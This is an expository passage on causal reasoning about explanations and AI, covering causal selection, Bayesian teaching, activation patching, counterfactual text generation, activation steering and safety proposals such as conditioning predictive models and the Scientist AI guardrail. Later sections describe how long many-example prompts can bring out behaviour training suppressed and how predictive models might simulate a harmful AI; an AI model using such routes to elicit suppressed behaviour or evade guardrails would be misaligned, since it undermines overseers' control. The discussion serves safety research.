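The model without selection fitted best by a wide margin. Its correlation with participants' average choices was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the full model. Yet when all the observed events had occurred, participants tended to favour the rarer one, as the selection model predicts. Droop and colleagues conclude that people probably do select causes, but that their model doesn't fully capture how.

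Much of the misfit came from facts that participants could not observe, which they chose 61 per cent of the time, more often than the full model predicted. Droop and colleagues speculate that people like to pass on something they have worked out because it saves the listener from working it out too. That would be selection for an audience, but the experiment doesn't test the idea, because participants were choosing from a list and not talking to anybody.

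In *What Explains Causal Selection*, the philosopher James Woodward (2026) uses the evidence on selection to argue that judgements involving selection are one kind of causal judgement among many, and that no single concept of cause underlies them all. If he is right, we should not expect to learn which cause to mention from a better test for actual causes.

### Selection as inference about a listener

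A defender of the unified view can reply that choosing what to say is also an inference problem, with the listener's beliefs as part of the model. Bayesian teaching is a theory of this kind. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents it as a general model of explanation. A teacher wants a learner to reach a conclusion Θ, and chooses an explanation x with a probability proportional to the chance that x would lead the learner there:

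P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) / Σ_x′ P_L(Θ | x′)

The sum is over all the explanations the teacher could give. The learner updates by Bayes' rule, so P_L(Θ | x) is the learner's posterior for Θ after hearing x.

Suppose a match was lit and lightning struck, and either was enough to start the fire. We want the listener to conclude that both happened, but we may mention only one, and the listener just conditions on what we mention.

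| What the listener knows | Belief in both after hearing "match" | Belief in both after hearing "lightning" | Chance that the teacher says "lightning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a fire | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| There was a fire and lightning | 1 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The teacher becomes more likely to mention the match once the listener knows about the lightning. Halpern and Pearl needed a separate condition, EX4, to rule out explanations that use facts the listener already knows. Here it follows from the equations that such explanations are less likely, though they are still possible.

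People's selections also appear to help listeners. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the rule that determined the results of random draws from urns. Those who also heard which cause somebody had selected to explain each result came significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws, or who heard other kinds of explanation about which causes were relevant.

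### Teaching people to predict a classifier

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested the theory on explanations of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, and had to predict which category the network had chosen. For example, the network had labelled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. The teaching equation became

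P_T(examples | label, image) ∝ f_L(label | image, examples)

Here f_L is a simulated learner, a version of the same network with a new final layer that can learn categories from a few examples. The teacher looked for four training images, two from each category, that would lead the simulated learner to give the same label as the network. Applying the same principle to pixels produced maps highlighting the parts of each image that mattered most to the label.

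Yang and colleagues compared 66 participants who saw helpful examples and maps with 76 who saw neither. The figures are the percentages of correct predictions:

| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| Network was right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Network was wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed the network's answer would match their own. The explanations made them more willing to predict a mistake, which improved their predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of trials, and Yang and colleagues included twice as many mistakes as correct answers. If the network had been wrong only one time in five and the figures in the last two rows had stayed the same, the explanations would have lowered the overall figure from about 75 to 72 per cent.

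The comparison also does not isolate the effect of choosing explanations for a learner. Yang and colleagues tested this better in other groups by comparing helpful examples with random ones. Helpful examples improved predictions when the network was right but had no significant effect when it was wrong. Likewise, the simulated learner predicted which examples would help people only when the network was right. The improvement in spotting mistakes came from the maps, and no group saw maps with randomly chosen highlights. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a model of the learner can help choose examples, but only for cases that people already predicted fairly well.

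### The choices that remain

Bayesian teaching shows that we can calculate which explanation to select once we have specified the conclusion, the listener and the available explanations. We can test the model of the listener by checking whether people respond as the simulated learner does, but we can't check the choice of conclusion in the same way. In the fire where either cause was enough, the aim of teaching the listener that both occurred is best served by citing the lightning. Participants in the 2026 experiment, however, tended to select the more common cause, which here is the match. We could choose another conclusion, such as the rule that connects matches and lightning to fires, but we would then need a reason why the listener should learn the rule rather than the facts of this fire.

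The list of available explanations matters as well. If the teacher may say "there was a match and lightning", every listener reaches the right conclusion with probability 1. Nothing in the equation favours a shorter answer, so we have to add a cost:

P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x) exp(−cost(x))

For the listener who knows only that there was a fire, "lightning" is more likely to be chosen than the full answer when the penalty for the extra words exceeds log(1 / 0.70), or about 0.36. Even the original equation contains a utility function, because choosing in proportion to P_L means choosing in proportion to exp(U) with U = log P_L. In the test with ResNet-50, a user who mainly wants to catch mistakes should welcome the explanations, but one who wants as many correct predictions as possible from a reliable network should not.

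So the reply turns selection into a calculation, but someone must still choose what matters by specifying a utility function. This choice differs from the causal assumptions in a twin model, such as the assumption that an assigned dose of aspirin works like a chosen one. An experiment could in principle refute that assumption, but no experiment on listeners can show what they ought to learn.

Decisions need a utility function too, so this is less damaging to the unified view than it may sound. Dawid can't decide whether to take aspirin from two probability distributions alone, since he also has to say how bad each length of headache would be. When an explanation serves a decision, the decision can supply the utility. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to similar patients needs to know how much its absence mattered, even though that explanation's goodness is only 0.17. A hospital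 manager planning beds for the severely ill would find the severity more useful.

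## Explaining neural networks by intervention and inference

The examples and maps in Yang and colleagues' experiment helped people predict ResNet-50's answers but did not describe how it calculated them. Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the calculation by finding a simple algorithm that matches what happens inside a trained neural network. Each layer of the network turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

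A neural network is an unusually convenient causal model because its equations are stored in a file, whereas nobody can list everything that affects a headache. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. We can set any activation to any value and calculate exactly what follows. We can also run the same input twice, once with a change and once without, which we can't do with a patient. But the complete causal account is a list of billions of multiplications, and nobody could understand the network by reading it. We don't know which simpler description is right, if any is.

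### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation of a network with one from another input, and observes the change in output. It takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a base input and note the output.
2. Run it on a source input and save the activations of the part under study.
3. Run it on the base input again, but put the saved activations in place of that part's own. Everything that depends on them is recalculated.

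The third run is an intervention, do(H = h), where h is the value that H takes on the source input.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 2

For the input (3, 5), the three activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. For (7, 2), they are 5, 0 and 9, and the output is 7. If we run (3, 5) again with h₁ and h₂ set to their values for (7, 2), the output is (5 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 6.5.

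### A test for simpler descriptions

Here are two descriptions of how this network might work:

- Comparison: check whether the first number is at least as large as the second. If so, output the first number, and otherwise output the second.
- Sum and difference: add the two numbers, add the size of the difference between them, and halve the result.

Both give the right answer for every input, so we can't choose between them by looking at inputs and outputs. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, which requires the simpler model to predict the effects of interventions as well. It uses two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into values for the variables of the simpler model. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simpler model. The simpler model passes if

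τ(state of the network after intervention I) = state of the simpler model after intervention ω(I)

for every intervention I that has a translation. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene.

In the comparison model, h₁ and h₂ together stand for "the first number is at least as large". In the other model, they stand for the size of the difference, and h₃ stands for the sum.

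| Run | Network | Comparison | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, 5) with h₁ and h₂ from (7, 2) | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

The patch changes "the second number is larger" to "the first number is larger", so the comparison model predicts an output of 3. The network outputs 6.5, as the sum-and-difference model predicts. Geiger and colleagues present the comparison model as an abstraction of this network, but it fails their test when we patch h₁ and h₂.

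Descriptions of real networks are rarely exact, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches for which the simpler model predicts the network's output. If both numbers can be 1, 2 or 3, there are nine possible inputs and 81 pairs of base and source. The sum-and-difference model is right for all 81, and the comparison model is right for 19, or 23 per cent. The score depends on which patches we try. If the base and the source were always the same input, both models would score 100 per cent.

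In larger networks, a concept often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and the same neurons contribute to several concepts. Researchers can handle this with an alignment map, which converts the activations to new coordinates. They patch one of these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search adjusts the map to make the network's responses to patches match those of the proposed algorithm as closely as possible.

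### Incompatible explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation passes such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "xor", the rule that decided who won the guessing game. The network is small enough to search almost exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

One approach looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when the rest is deleted, and then interprets each neuron in it as a logic gate. In one very small network, this gave 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps under patching. In the same network, testing only two algorithms gave 159 perfect matches, including some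 for each. Together, the two approaches produced about 45,700 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The 159 matches are harder to dismiss than the circuit figure, because each match has a perfect score under patching, while a circuit only has to reproduce the outputs. In a larger set of experiments, the median number of such matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

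These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Some of the reduction came from making the network do more, so a language model might have fewer explanations for its size, but nobody can count them by exhaustive search.

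Alignment maps can make the problem much worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main further assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can be set to produce any possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

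They also show that such maps can be learned in practice. Their main language task is to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, this algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy under patching in untrained networks with random weights. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only in a fully trained network.

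The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, since its review of the evidence finds no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The two claims may be compatible, since a network can encode a concept without using it. Either way, the patching results alone don't justify the restriction to linear maps, which has much the same role as the choice of causal graph in the illness example.

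### Redundant parts and impossible states

Patching one component at a time is a but-for test, so it has the familiar problem with overdetermination. Suppose two neurons each copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. When x = 1, patching a 0 into one neuron doesn't change the output, because the other neuron is still 1. Only patching both changes it. Méloux and colleagues explain that circuit searches usually assess components individually because there are too many combinations to try. Such a search could discard both neurons and leave a circuit that doesn't work.

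Redundancy also means that more than one explanation can fit the same network. In this example, either neuron alone is a perfect circuit. The claim that only the first neuron carries x to the output even scores 75 per cent under patching if the base and source inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it fails only when the base is 1 and the source is 0.

Suppose the second neuron is a backup, which becomes 1 only if x is 1 and the first neuron is 0. When we patch a 0 into the first neuron, the backup becomes 1 and the output stays at 1, much as Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. Following Halpern, we can hold the backup at its actual value of 0 while we patch the first neuron. The output then falls to 0, which shows that the first neuron was a cause. We can actually run this test in a network, though again we can't try every witness set unless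 the network is small.

The test also puts the network into a state that it never reaches in normal operation. With x = 1, one of the two neurons is always 1, but the test sets both to 0. Activations taken from real inputs can still combine into an impossible state. In the network that finds the larger number, patching h₁ and h₂ from (1, 13) into a run on (3, 5) gives a difference of 12 and a sum of 8. No two positive numbers have that sum and difference, but the network still outputs 10.

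An impossible state can make a component look important when it isn't. Suppose one neuron copies x but nothing reads it. A second neuron is 0 for every input, and the output is 1 if that neuron is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise. In normal operation the output is always 0, so x has no effect on it. The source x = 1 has activations (1, 0) and the base x = 0 has (0, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction, in which both neurons increase equally, gives the base the source's position along the diagonal and so moves it to (½, ½). The second neuron is now above 0.25, so the output becomes 1 and x appears to control it.

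Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this kind of error. Makelov and others warned that patching can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. Someone planning to edit the network needs to know what it does in the states the edit will produce, even if it never reached them before. But if the aim is to explain why the unedited network gave a particular answer, a pathway that was inactive at the time should get little weight.

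### A posterior over explanations

If many explanations pass, a Bayesian could give each a prior probability and update it on the patching results instead of picking a favourite. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation merely because it involves one more node. A prior that halves with each additional node would favour the simpler explanation by only two to one, and we could take both into account when predicting the effect of an edit. We could also choose the next patch to be one for which the leading explanations predict different results. A single patch was enough to distinguish the two descriptions of the network that finds the larger number.

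But patching can't change the relative probabilities of explanations that predict the same result for every patch we can make, just as the records could not change the prior for q. With a flat prior, the 159 perfect matches would still be equally probable after any number of tests they all pass.

Another difficulty with approximate explanations is that a high posterior only means that one did better than the others on the list. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and one explanation predicts 950 of 1,000 patches correctly while another predicts 900. If each explanation gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.95, and we treat the patches as independent, the results favour the first explanation by a factor of 19⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁴. Its posterior would be practically 1 even though it is wrong in one case out of 20.

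None of the three papers discussed so far computes such a posterior. Méloux and colleagues count explanations without weighting them, and Sutter and colleagues measure how well algorithms fit under different maps. Geiger and colleagues use a probability distribution to grade approximate abstractions, but it is a distribution over the interventions we expect to make, not over which explanation is right.

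### What the model would have written

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network deterministically calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler then picks one at random according to these probabilities. To work out how a particular text would have read after an edit, we have to decide how to treat the sampler's randomness.

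As with the severely ill patient, the probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened, in this case which token the model would have chosen after an edit. Suppose there are four possible tokens, each with probability 0.25, and an edit changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45. The model originally chose the second token. One kind of sampler lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. The second token originally covered the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5. After the edit, most of that stretch belongs to the third token, so the same random point now gives the third token with probability 0.8, even though the edit didn't change either token's probability.

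The usual choice for counterfactual text avoids such switches. It gives every token its own noise number, g, from a Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ). The sampler picks the token with the highest score:

score = log(probability of the token) + g

This rule selects each token with exactly the right probability. With the same noise before and after the edit, the second token would stay selected with probability 0.83, the fourth would replace it with probability 0.17, and the third would never replace it.

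Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use this rule to change part of a text and see how the rest would have continued. They store the state of the random number generator at every step, so they can replay the original noise exactly. In their illustration, a model generates the answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and replaying the noise produces a continuation in which purple is the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, the model instead generates a thank-you to the user for asking, followed by the same question in return.

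Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, edit the network instead of the text, and they infer the noise from the text. This is abduction, and it works separately at each position:

1. Calculate the original model's probability for every token.
2. Draw a score for the token that appears in the text. The highest score always has a standard Gumbel distribution, whichever token wins.
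3. Draw a score for every other token from its own distribution, but only from values below the winning score.
4. Subtract the log probabilities to get the noise, and use that noise to generate text with the edited model.

Because the noise is reused, the model would reproduce the text word for word if the edit did nothing, so any difference must come from the edit. With fresh noise, even an unedited model would usually write something else.

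Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of several common ways of editing models. One method, MEMIT, makes a small change to a network's weights to alter a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The researchers also tested steering models towards honesty, changing how models represent gender, and training a model to follow instructions. For each edit, the original model continued 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia. These were unrelated to the edit, so ideally the edited model would have written the same continuations. MEMIT was the most precise method, but the texts from models it edited still differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent in edit distance, a measure of how many changes it takes to turn one text into the other.

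Edit distance exaggerates the direct effect, because one changed token alters the context for everything that follows. The examples nevertheless show unwanted changes. In one, the original sentence had the Louvre founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, while the edited version had it founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

The edit also often failed to make the intended change. Of 75 texts that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 per cent placed it in Rome after the edit and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. However, these figures don't show how often the edited model would write "Paris" in new text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always make the original token more likely than it would be in new text. For example, if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only options and an edit lowered the probability of "Paris"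 from 0.5 to 0.3, "Paris" would remain in 60 per cent of the texts that originally contained it. Some of the 45.4 per cent may therefore be due to the inferred noise rather than a weak edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is one choice among several, and justify it by its simplicity and long use in models of human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues need less justification for their choice because they build the sampler themselves and so know how it would have behaved. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a later paper on student writing, uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text. The noise can be useful for that purpose even if it doesn't describe how anyone produced the original.

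### Prompts as evidence and steering as a prior

Patching and editing intervene on a network, while a prompt gives it more input. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that prompts and one kind of intervention, activation steering, both affect a language model by changing its belief in a concept. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations in one layer. To make a vector for a concept, the researchers subtract the average activations for contrasting prompts from the average for prompts that express the concept.

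Their account starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The log odds of a concept after a prompt are the log odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence in the prompt. They assume that steering changes the first part and examples in the prompt change the second:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The number a measures how strongly steering affects the log odds, γ how strongly the examples affect them, and α how quickly the effect of additional examples diminishes. The probability that the model behaves according to the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

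The equation makes three predictions. As examples accumulate, the probability should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). It should also follow an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. And the two effects should add up, so that steering changes how many examples it takes for the concept to become more likely than not:

N = (−(am + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

For instance, with a = 1.5, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the results are:

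| Steering strength | Examples needed for a probability of one half | Probability after 36 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 36 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.95 |

Near the crossover, a small change in steering or prompt length can sharply change the model's behaviour. This matters for safety because long prompts with many examples can bring out behaviour that training has suppressed.

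Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Their prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a certain thing, each with the answer that fitted the persona. They fitted a, b, γ and α using data from some steering strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points.

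The equation fits only for moderate steering, since very strong steering takes the activations outside the range where it works. Steering usually had an effect in only one or a few layers, and in some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts barely overlap, but *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness also changed a model's belief in anger.

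The data do not establish the Bayesian interpretation. With α fixed, the equation is an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α), which would give the same correlations without any reference to beliefs. The effect of additional examples also isn't quite what Bayes' rule would suggest. If the examples were independent, each would add the same amount to the log odds and α would be 0, but with α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds only about a twentieth as much as the first.

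The results support the claim that the two effects are additive. If steering made the model give each example more weight, γ would change with m, and a single value would not fit so well. But the results can't show that steering changes the prior. Bigelow and colleagues interpret it that way because steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A fixed piece of extra evidence would cause the same shift, and only the sum of prior and evidence affects the model's answers.

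## Safety proposals that rely on probabilistic prediction

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the prompt for the next one. The user's text can be evidence about the world, but the model's own text is only a sample from its predictions. This difference matters for safety proposals that use AI systems to predict rather than pursue goals, as soon as somebody chooses actions based on the predictions or publishes a prediction that people react to.

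### Choices that look like evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where it is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

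The model predicts the expert correctly. But suppose it chooses in the expert's place, without information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on that choice, it predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 contained the prize whenever the expert opened it. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The location of the prize, θ, is a confounder. It determined the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's. The correction is to treat the model's own action a as an intervention and only the outcome o as an observation:

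P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. The calculation should include it only when the expert, rather than the model, chooses a.

The error gets worse when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues simulate what amounts to five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert starts with a probability of 0.20 that machine 3 is the best. After it plays machine 3 once, the probability becomes:

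| Result | If the choice counts as evidence | If the choice counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Machine 3 does not pay out | 0.33 | 0.08 |

When the model treats its choice as evidence, even a loss on machine 3 raises the odds that machine 3 is the best. The expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each loss therefore doubles the odds of machine 3 against any other machine, which makes the model more likely to play it again. In one simulated run, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs without the correction, but ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs with it.

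We can also describe the correction with a twin model, in which the choice depends on θ in the expert's setting but not in the model's. Both descriptions require someone to specify the causal structure, because conditioning on the choice would be right if opening a box determined where the prize was.

In a conversation, the model's tokens are actions and the user's tokens are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. Suppose cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely to be on the menu, and the people who wrote the training text were right about menus 95 per cent of the time. The model happens to generate "cheeseburgers", and a customer who is right 80 per cent of the time then says "tacos". If the model's own sentence counts as evidence, the probability of cheeseburgers is still 0.83, whereas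 treating the sentence as an action gives the correct probability of 0.20.

The error is small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear. To remove it in general, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model predicts what an expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who has seen everything so far, then reveals what they would have done, and the model is penalised more the less probability it gave to that action. The expert must be available during training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because a recording doesn't show what the expert would do after the model acts differently. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from an expert who knew something else. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

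### Conditioning on success

We can also use a predictive model for planning by conditioning on the result we want and taking the action the model then predicts. This goes wrong when the result and the action have a common cause.

In the illness example, only 29 of the 65 patients who recovered had taken the drug. A planner that conditions on recovery and copies the predicted treatment would therefore give the drug to only 45 per cent of patients, even though the drug helps both mildly and severely ill patients. This happens because conditioning on recovery raises the probability that the illness is mild from 0.50 to 0.63, and mildly ill patients seldom took the drug. But wanting a patient to recover does not make the illness milder, and Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason that planning by conditioning on a goal fails in general.

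*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines a more ambitious use. We might get a powerful predictive model to produce, say, research on AI safety by giving it a context in which such research exists and letting it predict the text. However, the context is also evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.99 to a human author and 0.01 to an AI system with harmful aims:

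| What we ask for | Chance that a human produces it | Chance that the AI produces it | Probability that the AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent paper | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| A solution to a very hard problem | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The model may be perfectly accurate in both rows, but in the second, that means predicting what a harmful AI would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as a general trade-off, in which getting more out of the model requires conditioning on something less likely, and that adds "simulation risk", the risk that what the model predicts is itself dangerous.

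We could condition on the author being human. But if one human author in a thousand secretly had help from such an AI, the probability of secret help given a solution would be 0.83. An intervention that set the author to an unaided human would block this inference, but it would leave the chance of success at one in 10,000. Somebody would have to sample thousands of failed papers and recognise the good one.

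*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that conditioning on a good outcome can still be much better than just hoping for one, as long as the model's probability that a malign superintelligent AI already exists is well below 50 per cent.

### When an agent must have learned a causal model

A model trained on a single observational distribution can have the wrong causal structure and still predict that distribution perfectly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this can't happen to an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

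They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network with a decision and a utility, which is a number measuring how well things turn out. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, whatever the values of the others. There are also mixtures of shifts, in which each happens with a given probability. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies and has a policy for each. The theorem assumes that:

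- the decision affects the utility directly, and not by changing other variables that affect it;
- the best decision depends on the distribution of the environment, so no single policy is always best;
- the agent's policy is optimal for every shift and mixture in the set.

For almost all environments of this kind, the policies determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies determine an approximate causal model, whose errors are roughly proportional to the agent's losses when the losses are small. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the optimal policies.

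The barometer example shows how policies can reveal causal structure. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether it will rain and 0 otherwise, without seeing the barometer. We tell it that somebody has made the weather dry with probability r, and has otherwise forced the barometer to read low. The chance of rain is then

(1 − r) × P(rain | do(low reading))

and the best guess switches from "rain" to "dry" when this falls below one half. If the barometer drives the weather, the chance of rain after forcing a low reading is 0.75, so the switch comes at r = 1/3. If the weather drives the barometer, the chance is 0.5, and the agent should guess "dry" for any r above zero. We can therefore infer the direction of the arrow from the guesses. If the agent's average score could be up to 0.02 below the best possible, the switching point would still tell us the 0.75 to within about 0.02.

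The theorem does not imply that a network stores its causal model in one place or in a readable form. It also assumes a near-optimal policy for every possible shift, which no real agent has. The condition on the decision excludes many ordinary tasks, such as prescribing a drug that works by lowering blood pressure. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to agents whose decisions act through other variables. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that if an agent can achieve many goals requiring several steps, its policy contains a predictive model of the environment.

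The theorem suggests that safety proposals can't rely on a highly adaptable agent not knowing what its actions cause. In the Scientist AI proposal, a useful system needs this knowledge, and the design is meant to keep it separate from goals.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. They propose a system with plenty of intelligence, few ways of affecting the world and no goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories:

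P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length of theory in bits) × P(data | theory)

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) P(theory | X, data), adding over theories

For example, suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to write down. The first has weight 8/9 and the second 1/9. If the first gives a proposed action a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm and the second gives it 0.9, the weighted average is 0.10. A system that relied on the best theory alone would report 0.001. Bengio and colleagues want to use the averaged figure in a guardrail that would block an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high.

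The theories are causal because a guardrail has to predict what an action would do. Records might show that emergency shutdowns of a power plant usually accompany accidents. If the guardrail conditioned on a shutdown, it could predict an accident and block the shutdown that would prevent harm. Causal theories also allow counterfactual questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about a world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast, for instance, can't depend on how voters would react to it.

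The theories consist of statements in ordinary or formal language, which people can read and question. The system must also distinguish between "somebody said X" and "X is true", since a model that only predicts text learns what people would say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction a requirement for the training data. If the Flat Earth Society makes a claim, the data must record that the society made it. Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable, and the system estimates the probability that it is.

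In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. Suppose the question is whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a sketch of a proof. If the sketch is valid with probability 0.9, and the conjecture has probability 0.3 if the sketch is invalid, then the conjecture's overall probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The statement about the sketch is used to calculate the answer, not just to justify it afterwards. The Predictor can also answer without these intermediate steps.

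### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast is an action, even if the system that made the forecast has no goals, so the 2026 paper treats it as an intervention. If the Predictor instead conditioned on the publication of a forecast that a bank will fail, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble, because forecasters usually have reasons for their forecasts. Intervening on the forecast changes only the predictions about what happens afterwards.

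A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor would still give q after taking its release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Suppose a bank's depositors panic if the forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5. The bank fails with probability 0.9 if they panic and 0.1 if they don't. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both consistent, meaning that each matches the probability of failure that results from it. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either, although the 0.9 forecast is far worse for the bank. If a high forecast led to a rescue instead of a panic, there might be no consistent forecast.

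Bengio and colleagues move this choice out of the trained network and into a separate program, the scaffold, which follows explicit rules that people can audit. The scaffold might choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, or withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The 2026 paper requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The formal condition is, roughly, that training must treat futures the same way if the prior does not distinguish between them.

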